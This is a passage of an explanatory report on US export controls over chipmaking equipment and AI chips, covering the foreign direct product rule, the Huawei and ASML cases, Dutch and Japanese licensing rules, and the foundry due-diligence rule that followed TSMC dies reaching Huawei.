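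For some items the limit is zero, so any controlled American content brings them under US law. In October 2023 BIS set the limit to zero for certain immersion DUV machines, including ASML's older NXT:1980i, bound for Chinese factories that make advanced logic chips. The machines presumably contain less than 25% controlled US content, since otherwise the change would have been unnecessary. But the zero limit applies only if the exporting country does not control the machines itself. Japan began controlling them in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so the zero limit no longer covers exports from either country.

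BIS also regulates what "US persons" do, whatever goods they handle. The term includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), currently requires them to have a licence to deliver or service equipment for a Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, or to approve its delivery, even if the equipment has no American content. When this rule began in October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

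A year later BIS exempted from the rule people who work for companies based in the United States or in partner countries such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, unless the company has a Chinese majority owner. ASML still warns investors about limits on its American employees, but the remaining limits mostly concern weapons and military intelligence. The rule now mainly stops Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories as employees of Chinese firms or as independent contractors.

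### The Huawei rule

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can apply to goods with no American parts. A foreign-made item may be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product of that technology. For example, if TSMC etches a chip in Taiwan with a machine that Lam Research designed in California, the chip may be subject to the EAR because the machine is a direct product of American technology. Testing equipment also counts as essential.

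On its own, this test would cover nearly every advanced chip in the world. BIS therefore combines it with a condition about the destination, the buyer or the use, and has written roughly a dozen versions with different combinations. The oldest covers products made with sensitive technology that foreign companies receive only after giving a written assurance about where it and its products will go.

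The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) became famous when the US used it against Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, which stopped American firms from selling to it without a licence. But TSMC made Huawei's most important chips, and these had too little American content to fall under the de minimis rule. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that Huawei had designed and a foreign factory had made with American tools. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so BIS extended the rule to those in August. The current licence requirement dates from the August rule, according to BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. It applies whenever Huawei is a party to the transaction.

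TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei in September 2020, and Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, partly because it had also sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. In the substitution test, b was close to zero because every foundry that could make Huawei's best chips used American tools. TSMC and Samsung both obeyed the US rule, and their governments did not tell them to do otherwise.

### From one company to whole countries

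In 2022 BIS began to use the FDPR against countries. It wrote versions for Russia and Belarus within a day of the invasion of Ukraine, but exempted exporters in countries that promised to adopt similar controls, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions Excluded Countries* (2022) explains. The exemption gave governments a reason to adopt those controls, because their companies could then deal with their own licensing office instead of the American one.

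The October 2022 rules introduced versions of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips and for supercomputers in China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, they also widened US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a training company's guide, says this last measure reused the approach taken with Huawei.

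The controls on AI chips depend on the advanced-computing version of the FDPR. TSMC can make an Nvidia processor in Taiwan and a contractor can put it in a server in Mexico without the chip entering the United States. The rule lets BIS require a licence to send that server to China.

The reach of US law over goods made abroad has grown. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to license AI chips worldwide, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the plan's worldwide jurisdiction. A chip made with American technology can therefore be subject to the Export Administration Regulations anywhere, though exporters need a licence only for some destinations. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*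 (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those destinations, with an exclusion for American companies there.

The November rule also covers how data centres use chips after the sale. Operators need a licence to give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents remote access to computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The rule has no de minimis limit and no exemption for a data centre that bought its chips before it had any Chinese customers.

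### The equipment rules of December 2024

Until 2024 BIS had not used the FDPR to stop the Dutch and Japanese tool sales that were undermining its controls. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they might use the rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. ASML's shares fell about a tenth in a day. Two weeks later Reuters reported that the planned rule would exempt Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. In September the Dutch government started requiring its own licences for the NXT:1970i and 1980i.

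BIS announced the final rules on 2 December. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), officials complained that Chinese companies had continued to buy foreign tools that depended on American technology. They created two new versions of the FDPR:

- The equipment rule covers the most advanced types of tool if they are going to China or another country under a US arms embargo.
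- The footnote 5 rule covers a wider range of tools and parts, but only for companies that carry a "footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS has since extended it to any Chinese plant making advanced logic or DRAM chips.

A companion rule added 140 names to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, though not all of them carry the footnote.

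Both versions extend US jurisdiction to tools that contain a chip made with American equipment. BIS told exporters to treat any chip inside a listed tool as a warning sign, because American machines are so common in chip factories. A Dutch machine with German optics can therefore come under US law because of a controller chip worth a few euros. BIS also set the de minimis limit to zero for listed tools that contain a US-origin chip.

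The exemptions undo much of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries whose exporters are generally exempt from the new licence requirements. They include the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS said it exempted these countries because their governments belong to the international control regimes and have the legal authority to control the tools. It did not require them to have used that authority, so the condition is looser than the one for Russia. Other countries can become exempt from the equipment rule by adopting equivalent controls.

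The exemption also depends on where a shipment starts. Under this rule, ASML needs no licence to send an older immersion machine from the Netherlands to a footnote 5 company, but it needs one to send the same machine from a warehouse in Singapore.

It is hard to say who won. The threat may have pushed the Dutch government to act in September, but the negotiations are secret and the timing is weak evidence. The United States also gained little, because BIS already required licences for those older machines when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. The main change was that officials in The Hague now made the decision. But BIS kept its claim to jurisdiction, because the exemption from the equipment rule removes only the licence requirement. BIS can also shorten the list of exempt countries without a vote in Congress or a public consultation.

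As a concession to the problem of backfilling, BIS also reviews case by case any application to supply a footnote 5 company if a foreign tool that needs no American licence does the same job, unless the company's own listing provides otherwise.

### A Dutch machine in a Chinese factory

Suppose ASML builds an immersion DUV machine in Veldhoven, the Netherlands. The light source comes from its plant in San Diego, and the control electronics contain ordinary chips from Taiwan. ASML sells the machine to a Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced logic chips, and Dutch engineers install and maintain it. The table shows how the US rules in force in August 2026 apply to this example, leaving aside Dutch law. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would widen US jurisdiction.

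| Step | Does US law apply, and on what ground? | Does ASML need a US licence? |
|---|---|---|
| The light source leaves San Diego for Veldhoven | Yes: it is in the United States and of US origin | Usually not, for the Netherlands |
| ASML builds it into the machine | Not under the 25% rule, if controlled US parts are worth less than that | No |
| ASML sells an older model, such as the NXT:1980i | Not under the 2023 zero limit, because the Netherlands now controls the machine itself | No |
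| ASML sells a newer model, such as the NXT:2100i | Yes: the equipment rule, because of the chips inside | No, if ASML ships from the Netherlands |
| Dutch engineers install and maintain the machine | No, if they use no US-origin parts, software or technology | No |
| An American employee of ASML helps them | The US-person rule excludes individuals working for Dutch companies | No |
| The engineers replace a part of the light source | Yes: the part is of US origin, wherever ASML stores it | Yes, because the factory makes advanced chips |

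The footnote 5 rule may also cover the older model, but with the same exemption for shipments from the Netherlands. ASML still needs American licences for some immersion machines, probably partly because of American subsystems and shipments from other countries.

In practice, the Dutch government decides whether a machine can be sold from Veldhoven. American control is strongest after delivery, when the machine needs new parts. The laser chamber in a DUV light source wears out, and BIS can refuse a licence for a replacement from San Diego. It has no comparable control over a Dutch engineer who adjusts Dutch components, so the effect of an American servicing ban depends on what allied governments allow.

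If the Chinese factory later sold the machine to a footnote 5 company in China, US law could require a licence for that sale too, because the rules cover changes of user within a country. But BIS would be unlikely to learn of the sale, since the seller, the buyer and the machine would all be in China.

### What gives the claim force

BIS cannot seize a machine at ASML's factory in Veldhoven, so its power over foreign companies comes from what they have in the United States or want from it. The Export Control Reform Act allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and prison terms of up to 20 years. The maximum civil fine is the greater of about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Immersion machines cost tens of millions of dollars each, so a fine for selling a few could be very large. ASML could not simply refuse to pay, because it has factories,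 employees and investors in the United States.

In 2023 Seagate, a hard drive maker with headquarters in California and factories in Asia, agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling Huawei more than seven million drives after the August 2020 foreign direct product rule. Its two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate decided that the rule did not cover its drives. The case shows that the Bureau of Industry and Security can enforce the rule against foreign-made goods, but Seagate was easy to penalize because its managers and much of its business were American.

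BIS can also cut a company off from American goods. When it did this to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE in April 2018, ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks because it could not build its products without American chips. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion. An Entity listing can have a similar effect. The threat of a cutoff is less credible against ASML, since TSMC needs ASML's machines to make American companies' chips.

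In its November 2026 rule, BIS also put pressure on governments, warning that countries that tolerate evasion of the AI chip controls could face import restrictions or tougher licensing.

### What limits it

An exporter usually breaks the FDPR only if it knows, or has reason to know, where a product is going and who will use it. To prove this, BIS needs company records, witnesses and sometimes a factory visit, and most of this evidence is abroad. Under BIS regulations, officers working abroad should respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and in China they cannot inspect anything without the government's cooperation.

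Listed companies can currently often buy through subsidiaries that are not on the Entity List. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list's restrictions, including the related versions of the FDPR, to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended this rule in November after a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

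A host government can also order companies to ignore American law. The EU's Blocking Statute, adopted in 1996, forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It does not cover the chip rules, although the EU could add them. Since 2021 China has had blocking rules under which Chinese firms can sue companies that obey foreign restrictions. Such laws offer companies little protection, because the EAR does not excuse violations that foreign law requires. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies left Iran despite the Blocking Statute, because the American market was worth more to them.

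Companies can also escape US jurisdiction by redesigning their products, though this takes longer. The Japanese company Gigaphoton makes DUV light sources that compete with the ones from San Diego, so a toolmaker could probably replace the most valuable American part of an immersion machine. Replacing the chips would be harder, because they would have to come from a factory with no American equipment, and even Chinese factories have plenty of it. The December 2024 rules are therefore much harder to design around than the satellite rules were. But they also claim jurisdiction over goods with a much weaker connection to the United States, which gives other governments more reason to resist.

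### Does the United States have the right?

American officials first cite the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises controls on exports and re-exports that could strengthen the military power of rivals. In the December 2024 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that it was only closing a gap, because the same tools already needed a licence if they came from the United States and the foreign ones could not exist without American technology. Lawyers can also cite the protective principle of international law, which allows a state to act against some conduct abroad that threatens its security.

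Another argument, based on consent, is that companies choose to use American technology and so can be said to accept the conditions attached to it. This is convincing for the oldest version of the FDPR, where the foreign recipient has given a written assurance. It is much less convincing for a toolmaker that bought a standard chip from a distributor without promising anything.

Opponents reply that goods and technology have no nationality, so a Dutch company selling a Dutch machine from Dutch soil is subject to Dutch law. European governments made this argument in 1982. The Reagan administration was trying to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to deliver equipment based on American technology. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texan company, cited the ban when it refused to deliver sensors to a French customer for use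 in the Soviet Union. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, finding that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction over the sale. France and Britain also told companies to fulfil their contracts, and Washington punished several firms by cutting them off from American goods. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982.

The Sensor judgment came from one Dutch court and binds nobody outside the Netherlands. American courts have said little about the modern rules, partly because the 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. The law itself also leaves the limits of American jurisdiction unclear. Congress gave BIS power over items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and BIS largely decides which items those are. BIS says part 734 describes only how far it has used its authority, not how far that authority extends.

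Another objection is that other countries can copy the method. Chinese officials have long condemned American "long-arm jurisdiction". *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who accuses Washington of putting its authority above other countries' sovereignty. Yet in October 2025 China announced a very similar rule for foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, before suspending it the next month. It is difficult to explain why American technology in a product should be enough to give Washington jurisdiction over it when Chinese materials would not give Beijing the same power.

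The Dutch government is now making the sovereignty argument against the MATCH Act. On 25 November 2026 Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The next day Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). The Netherlands already requires licences for ASML's immersion machines, so the dispute is partly about who decides, but it is also about how much to restrict, because Sjoerdsma fears that the bill could end ASML's business in China.

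## What did Japan and the Netherlands agree to, and where do their rules still differ?

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act, but it already requires licences for many of the machines the bill covers. It introduced these requirements in stages from 2023, after reaching an understanding with the United States and Japan that none of the three governments has published. Outsiders have had to infer its terms from officials' remarks and the Dutch and Japanese rules that followed.

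### The understanding of January 2023

People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the arrangement met both American aims, ruling out backfilling and restricting exports of advanced lithography machines. Some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because they had not yet settled all the details.

The Dutch had their own security reasons to agree. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded them to withhold EUV machines by showing Dutch leaders classified intelligence. A year later an internal Dutch defence ministry memo, which CSIS cites in its survey of allied law, concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would increase the chance that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons.

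Both governments also feared Chinese retaliation, and their companies had a lot of business to lose. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, describes a controversy in Tokyo, where some policymakers and industry leaders worried that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt firms with many Chinese customers. When the two governments announced their plans in March 2023, neither named China as the target or mentioned an agreement with the United States. They probably hoped this would make retaliation less likely, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. China's ambassador in The Hague still made a threat that month, telling a Dutch newspaper that China "won't just swallow this".

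The allies may have found it easier to agree because the US agency BIS had put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List in December 2022. The listing made it harder for SMEE to buy the foreign light sources and mirrors it would need to compete with ASML and Nikon.

### What allied law allows

The Wassenaar Arrangement was no help with immersion DUV machines. Its 42 members agree on which items need a licence, and each government then decides for itself whether to grant one. The Dutch could therefore refuse to license EUV machines, which were on the list, without writing a new rule. Immersion machines were not on it, because of a detail in the arithmetic. The list covers lithography machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, calculated with the Rayleigh formula, but it sets k₁ at 0.35. For an immersion machine, this gives:

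0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

The Dutch rule of 2023 kept the 45-nanometre threshold but lowered k₁ to its minimum, 0.25:

0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

This change brought immersion machines under export control. A "dry" DUV machine, which has no water under the lens and a numerical aperture of about 0.93, still has a calculated resolution of 52 nanometres and needs no licence.

Russia had made clear that it would veto any reform of the Wassenaar list, so supplier countries had to rely on their own laws.

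A 2021 EU regulation sets a common list of dual-use items that need a licence for export outside the Union. National governments handle the applications and could in theory approve every one. Article 9 lets a member state control further items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch trade minister used this power in 2023, which required neither a vote in parliament nor the consent of other member states. ASML had expected that parliament would have to pass a new law.

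EU law has no equivalents of the other main American tools, such as the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule. To target a particular country or company, EU governments generally have to use sanctions, which require unanimity.

When CSIS published its survey in March 2025, the EU's common list followed Wassenaar and similar groups, and the European Commission had said it lacked the legal power to adopt uniform controls. In September 2025 the Commission nevertheless added many items that the Netherlands had been controlling on its own, including the best immersion machines. The Dutch government then removed those items from its national list (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025). Since 15 November 2025, exporters in all 27 member states have needed a licence for these machines. Older immersion machines remain on the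 Dutch national list only.

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. It made major changes to the act after American intelligence discovered in 1987 that Toshiba Machine Company was supplying the Soviet Union with milling machines for submarine propellers. The act allows the trade ministry, METI, to require licences for goods that are not on any international list if exporting them would obstruct international peace and security. METI also keeps a list of foreign companies, but CSIS found that it covered only those with possible links to weapons of mass destruction. In early 2025 officials were planning a similar list for military users.

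German law matters because of Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics. In July 2024 Germany added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national list, and officials told CSIS they did so to match American rules. In principle the list applies to every country, though officials said EU members and other allies are effectively exempt. Earlier that year, Bloomberg reported that the United States had asked Germany to stop shipments of Zeiss components to China and that the German government was reluctant.

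### The Japanese and Dutch lists

Japan's list took effect in July 2023 and covers 23 types of machine, including immersion lithography machines and equipment for growing crystal layers, depositing and etching films, heating and cleaning wafers, and coating and inspecting masks. The list is long because Japanese companies make so many kinds of tool. In several categories, Tokyo Electron or Screen Holdings might otherwise have replaced American suppliers, so the list helps the US prevent backfilling as well as restrict lithography. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then trade minister, expected little effect on Japanese companies' earnings. In September 2024, Japan added certain electron microscopes and technology for the newest transistor designs, and in January 2025 METI announced plans to add 21 more items.

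The first Dutch list, in Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. It covered immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, such as the NXT:2050i and 2100i. Overlay measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one it has already printed. It is a sensible test because a factory that splits one layer into several exposures has to line them up almost perfectly. The list also covered three kinds of deposition tool and pellicles, the thin membranes that protect EUV masks from dust.

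The Dutch minister can revoke a licence for foreign or security policy reasons. The government did this around the end of 2023, when it partly revoked ASML's licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i to China.

A year later, the Dutch government extended the list in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) to machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres, which added the NXT:1970i and 1980i. It explained that these machines, too, can help make chips for advanced military uses. The rule took effect the day after publication, whereas in 2023 Chinese buyers had almost six months between the Dutch announcement and the start of the rule. The government expected only nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. ASML was sending dozens of immersion machines a year to China, so one licence presumably covers many machines.

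Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) extended the controls again from 1 April 2025, adding more deposition tools, equipment for cleaning, measurement and inspection, and software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks. It also requires a licence for any upgrade designed to make a controlled immersion machine process at least 1% more wafers an hour. Without this rule, a factory that could not buy another machine could have paid ASML to speed up the ones it had.

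### How the rules compare

The table shows the position in late 2026. For Japan, the entries on named companies and servicing date from CSIS's March 2025 survey, and the entry on licensing policy dates from July 2023.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older immersion DUV machines | No American maker. BIS claims jurisdiction over many foreign machines but exempts shipments from the Netherlands and Japan | Licence needed since September 2024 | Licence needed since July 2023 |
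| Named Chinese companies | Entity List, including SMIC, Huawei and YMTC | No list of its own; EU sanctions only | List for weapons programmes, with no public controls on Chinese chip firms |
| Components | Licence needed for parts going to advanced Chinese factories, and for many parts going to Chinese toolmakers | Licence needed for parts specially designed for listed machines | Licence needed for listed items; the 2023 arrangement had no rule on Chinese toolmakers |
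| Servicing | Licence needed for American parts and for work by US persons at advanced Chinese-owned factories, except staff of companies from partner countries | Licence needed for special parts, software and technology, but generally not for engineers' work alone | Services controlled only if linked to weapons of mass destruction |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for advanced Chinese-owned factories | Case by case | No presumption of denial |
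| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No equivalent | No equivalent |

### What a Chinese factory can still obtain

A Chinese factory that makes 28-nanometre chips can still apply, through ASML, for a licence to buy an NXT:1980i, an older immersion machine. Dutch officials consider the machine, the buyer, the intended use and the destination, and they may approve the sale even though they cannot rule out that the factory will later use the machine for 7-nanometre chips. Dutch policy clearly allows some trade with China, which ASML expects to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to Quell. Some of those sales are of dry DUV machines, which need no licence, so the sales figures do not show how many licences the Dutch government grants for older immersion machines.

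Japan does not restrict SMIC as a customer, so if SMIC's most advanced factories cannot get a licence for an ordinary American etching machine, they can buy a Japanese equivalent as long as it is not on Japan's export control list. This gap allowed ASML and Tokyo Electron to legally keep supplying companies that the United States had restricted. It is most useful to a factory that already has its hardest-to-replace machines and needs ordinary ones to complete a production line.

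**Components for Chinese toolmakers.** Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the US Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that the arrangement would have no controls aimed at the production of chipmaking tools in China. The Dutch list now covers parts specially designed for listed machines, but vacuum pumps, valves and precision motors usually have many uses. Chinese toolmakers can therefore buy good foreign components for machines that may eventually replace foreign ones. This does little for Chinese chip production today, but it could do more lasting damage to the controls than selling a few extra machines would.

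**Servicing.** The Dutch government could block much of the servicing of immersion machines by refusing licences, which gives it more power than the public debate suggests. Its control list covers specially designed parts, as well as software and technology for the "use" of listed machines, which under EU law includes maintenance and repair. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the government planned to let some of ASML's servicing licences expire, but it has not stopped servicing in general. The government cannot easily forbid an engineer's work that involves no controlled parts, software or technology, because EU rules on technical assistance apply mainly to weapons programmes and some military uses.

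This means that Chinese factories can keep using the machines they bought during the surge of 2023 and 2024 productively. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the news site IO+, says that China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, and that Chinese factories' yields would begin to suffer within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It gives no source for either figure, so they are rough guides at best. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also predicts that abruptly ending servicing would reduce the two companies' production capacity. It warns that this would raise memory prices for Western buyers too, at a time when supply is already a concern.

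**Goods from foreign subsidiaries.** Allied controls generally cover only goods exported from the country's own territory. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of several chemicals that chipmakers use, including hydrogen fluoride. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms responded by legally moving production of the chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea. A toolmaker could do the same with parts and simpler tools, but would find it much harder with a complex machine. American law covers some of this gap because its December 2024 exemption depends on the country a shipment leaves from, so goods shipped from a subsidiary elsewhere may not qualify.

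### The American complaint and the allies' answer

American officials argue that partial controls hurt American companies without depriving China of much. Wolf told the Senate that Dutch and Japanese firms could still export items and services that their American competitors could not. In December 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that when she set rules she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. Two months earlier, the leaders of the House Select Committee had written to Japan's ambassador asking for "urgent action". About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking tools in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China.

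Some American officials also doubt that the Dutch enforce the rules they have. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it. The Dutch foreign ministry replied that Dutch authorities make enforcement decisions under Dutch law, based on objective facts and their own risk assessment. The United States has published no evidence for its suspicion, but if correct, it would be far more serious than any of the legal gaps.

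The Dutch government explained its policy most fully in May 2026, in a written exchange between trade minister Sjoerdsma and member of parliament Hoogeveen (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). Sjoerdsma wrote that the Netherlands broadly shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. But he called the Dutch approach "surgical" and said that it treats all countries alike, judges each application on its merits and does not regard an export control as an export ban. He added that every country is responsible for its own export laws, and that broad restrictions could reduce chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade less predictable.

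The Dutch therefore disagree with Washington mainly about how many sales pose a real risk, and less about whether advanced chips have military uses. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML would lose money from such limits, but its argument could still be right.

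The Dutch legal argument is weaker than the political one. EU law makes it hard for the Netherlands to blacklist SMIC, but does not require the government to approve exports of immersion machines to the company. The Dutch have refused to license EUV machines for China since 2019 under a policy that is officially neutral between countries, and they could treat older immersion machines the same way. CSIS likewise concludes that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain the allies' reluctance. The Dutch and Japanese governments have chosen a more permissive licensing policy than the American one, and they could change it without a new law. The Netherlands would probably need a new law to create an equivalent of the Entity List.

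Fear of retaliation is harder to assess, because governments avoid discussing it. When members of parliament asked which Chinese countermeasures were realistic, Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, declined to speculate and said only that the chip industry's supply chains are sensitive to disruption. In September 2026, China restricted imports of dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical, from Japan, according to Japan Today's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. The measure shows that Japanese suppliers are exposed to such restrictions, whatever China's reason for it.

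The allies also question whether Washington is consistent. Park cites reports of disagreement within the Trump administration over whether Nvidia should keep selling AI chips designed for the Chinese market. IO+ reports that critics of the MATCH Act object that Nvidia still sells some advanced chips to China while Congress wants ASML to give up sales of older machines. American officials can reply that a chip becomes outdated within a few years, while a lithography machine can produce chips for decades. But it is hard for a Dutch minister to defend losses at ASML when an American company is selling AI hardware to China.

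The Netherlands still cooperates with the United States. On 23 June 2026, Sjoerdsma signed a declaration in Washington joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the Dutch government was lobbying against the MATCH Act that same week.

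## What follows from AI chips being made in Taiwan and South Korea?

Dutch and Japanese licensing officials decide whether many chipmaking machines can go to China. The United States needs less legal help from foreign governments to control finished AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule already reaches nearly every advanced chip that TSMC or Samsung makes. But the rule is only useful if somebody knows who is buying the chips. The foundry, the memory maker and the server assembler are usually foreign companies, and each has to identify its customers. If one of them is careless, or a customer lies, foreign police and customs officers are usually better placed than American ones to notice.

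*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a gap in the American chip controls. The controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries, but they provide no means of doing either.

### The dies TSMC made for Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. The die matched a design TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). Sophgo said it had nothing to do with the Huawei investigation and had given TSMC evidence of this.

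Estimates of the number of dies vary. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly 3 million, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates more than 2.9 million.

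These are large numbers for Huawei. SemiAnalysis estimates that it shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly the 910B, which uses one die. For 2025 it expected 805,000, of which 653,000 would be the 910C, which uses two. If all the others were 910Bs, the dies needed for both years come to:

507,000 + 152,000 + (2 × 653,000) ≈ 1.97 million

The TSMC dies alone could have supplied two years of Huawei's production. They fell slightly short of that because SMIC made some of the dies in those processors and packaging ruins others. But they gave Huawei a product to sell while SMIC was still struggling to make its own dies.

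BIS had the authority to stop the shipments under its 2020 Huawei rule but evidently did not know that Huawei was involved. Taiwan's government could also have stopped them, but it had not yet put Huawei on its own control list, and listing Huawei would not have blocked a sale to Sophgo, which was not on the list either. Requiring a licence for every advanced AI die sent to any Chinese designer would have worked much better than listing companies by name, and either government could have done so. In November 2024, Reuters reported that the United States had ordered TSMC to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers.

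TSMC had the best chance of noticing. Reuters reported in April 2025 that it might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. Since the maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, a $1 billion penalty would imply sales of at least $500 million. TSMC has also warned investors about the limits of its checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee*.

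### What a foundry can know about its customer

From October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was inadequate. Some chips with fewer transistors are powerful enough to need a licence. A customer can also order a die just below the limit and hire another company to package it into something more powerful. The foundry's contract may forbid it to examine the design file, and even with the file it may struggle to work out how the chip will perform.

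The new rule, which took effect in January 2025, therefore relies on two things that are easier to check: the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. BIS now presumes that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better is a restricted AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) gives three ways around the licence requirement:

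- The chip's designer is one that BIS has approved or authorised, and it attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies the transistor count.
- A packaging company approved by BIS verifies the count.

The usual limit for the second and third routes is 30 billion transistors. BIS also added Sophgo and 15 other organisations to the Entity List.

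This was a sensible repair, but the Trump administration soon weakened it by accident. The foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide licence requirement, and BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a July 2026 letter that foundries might again be free to make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries outside China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited press reports that chips might be getting through but identified no shipment. A month later John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. His letter (*Moolenaar*, 2026) said that many companies already seemed to think it did.

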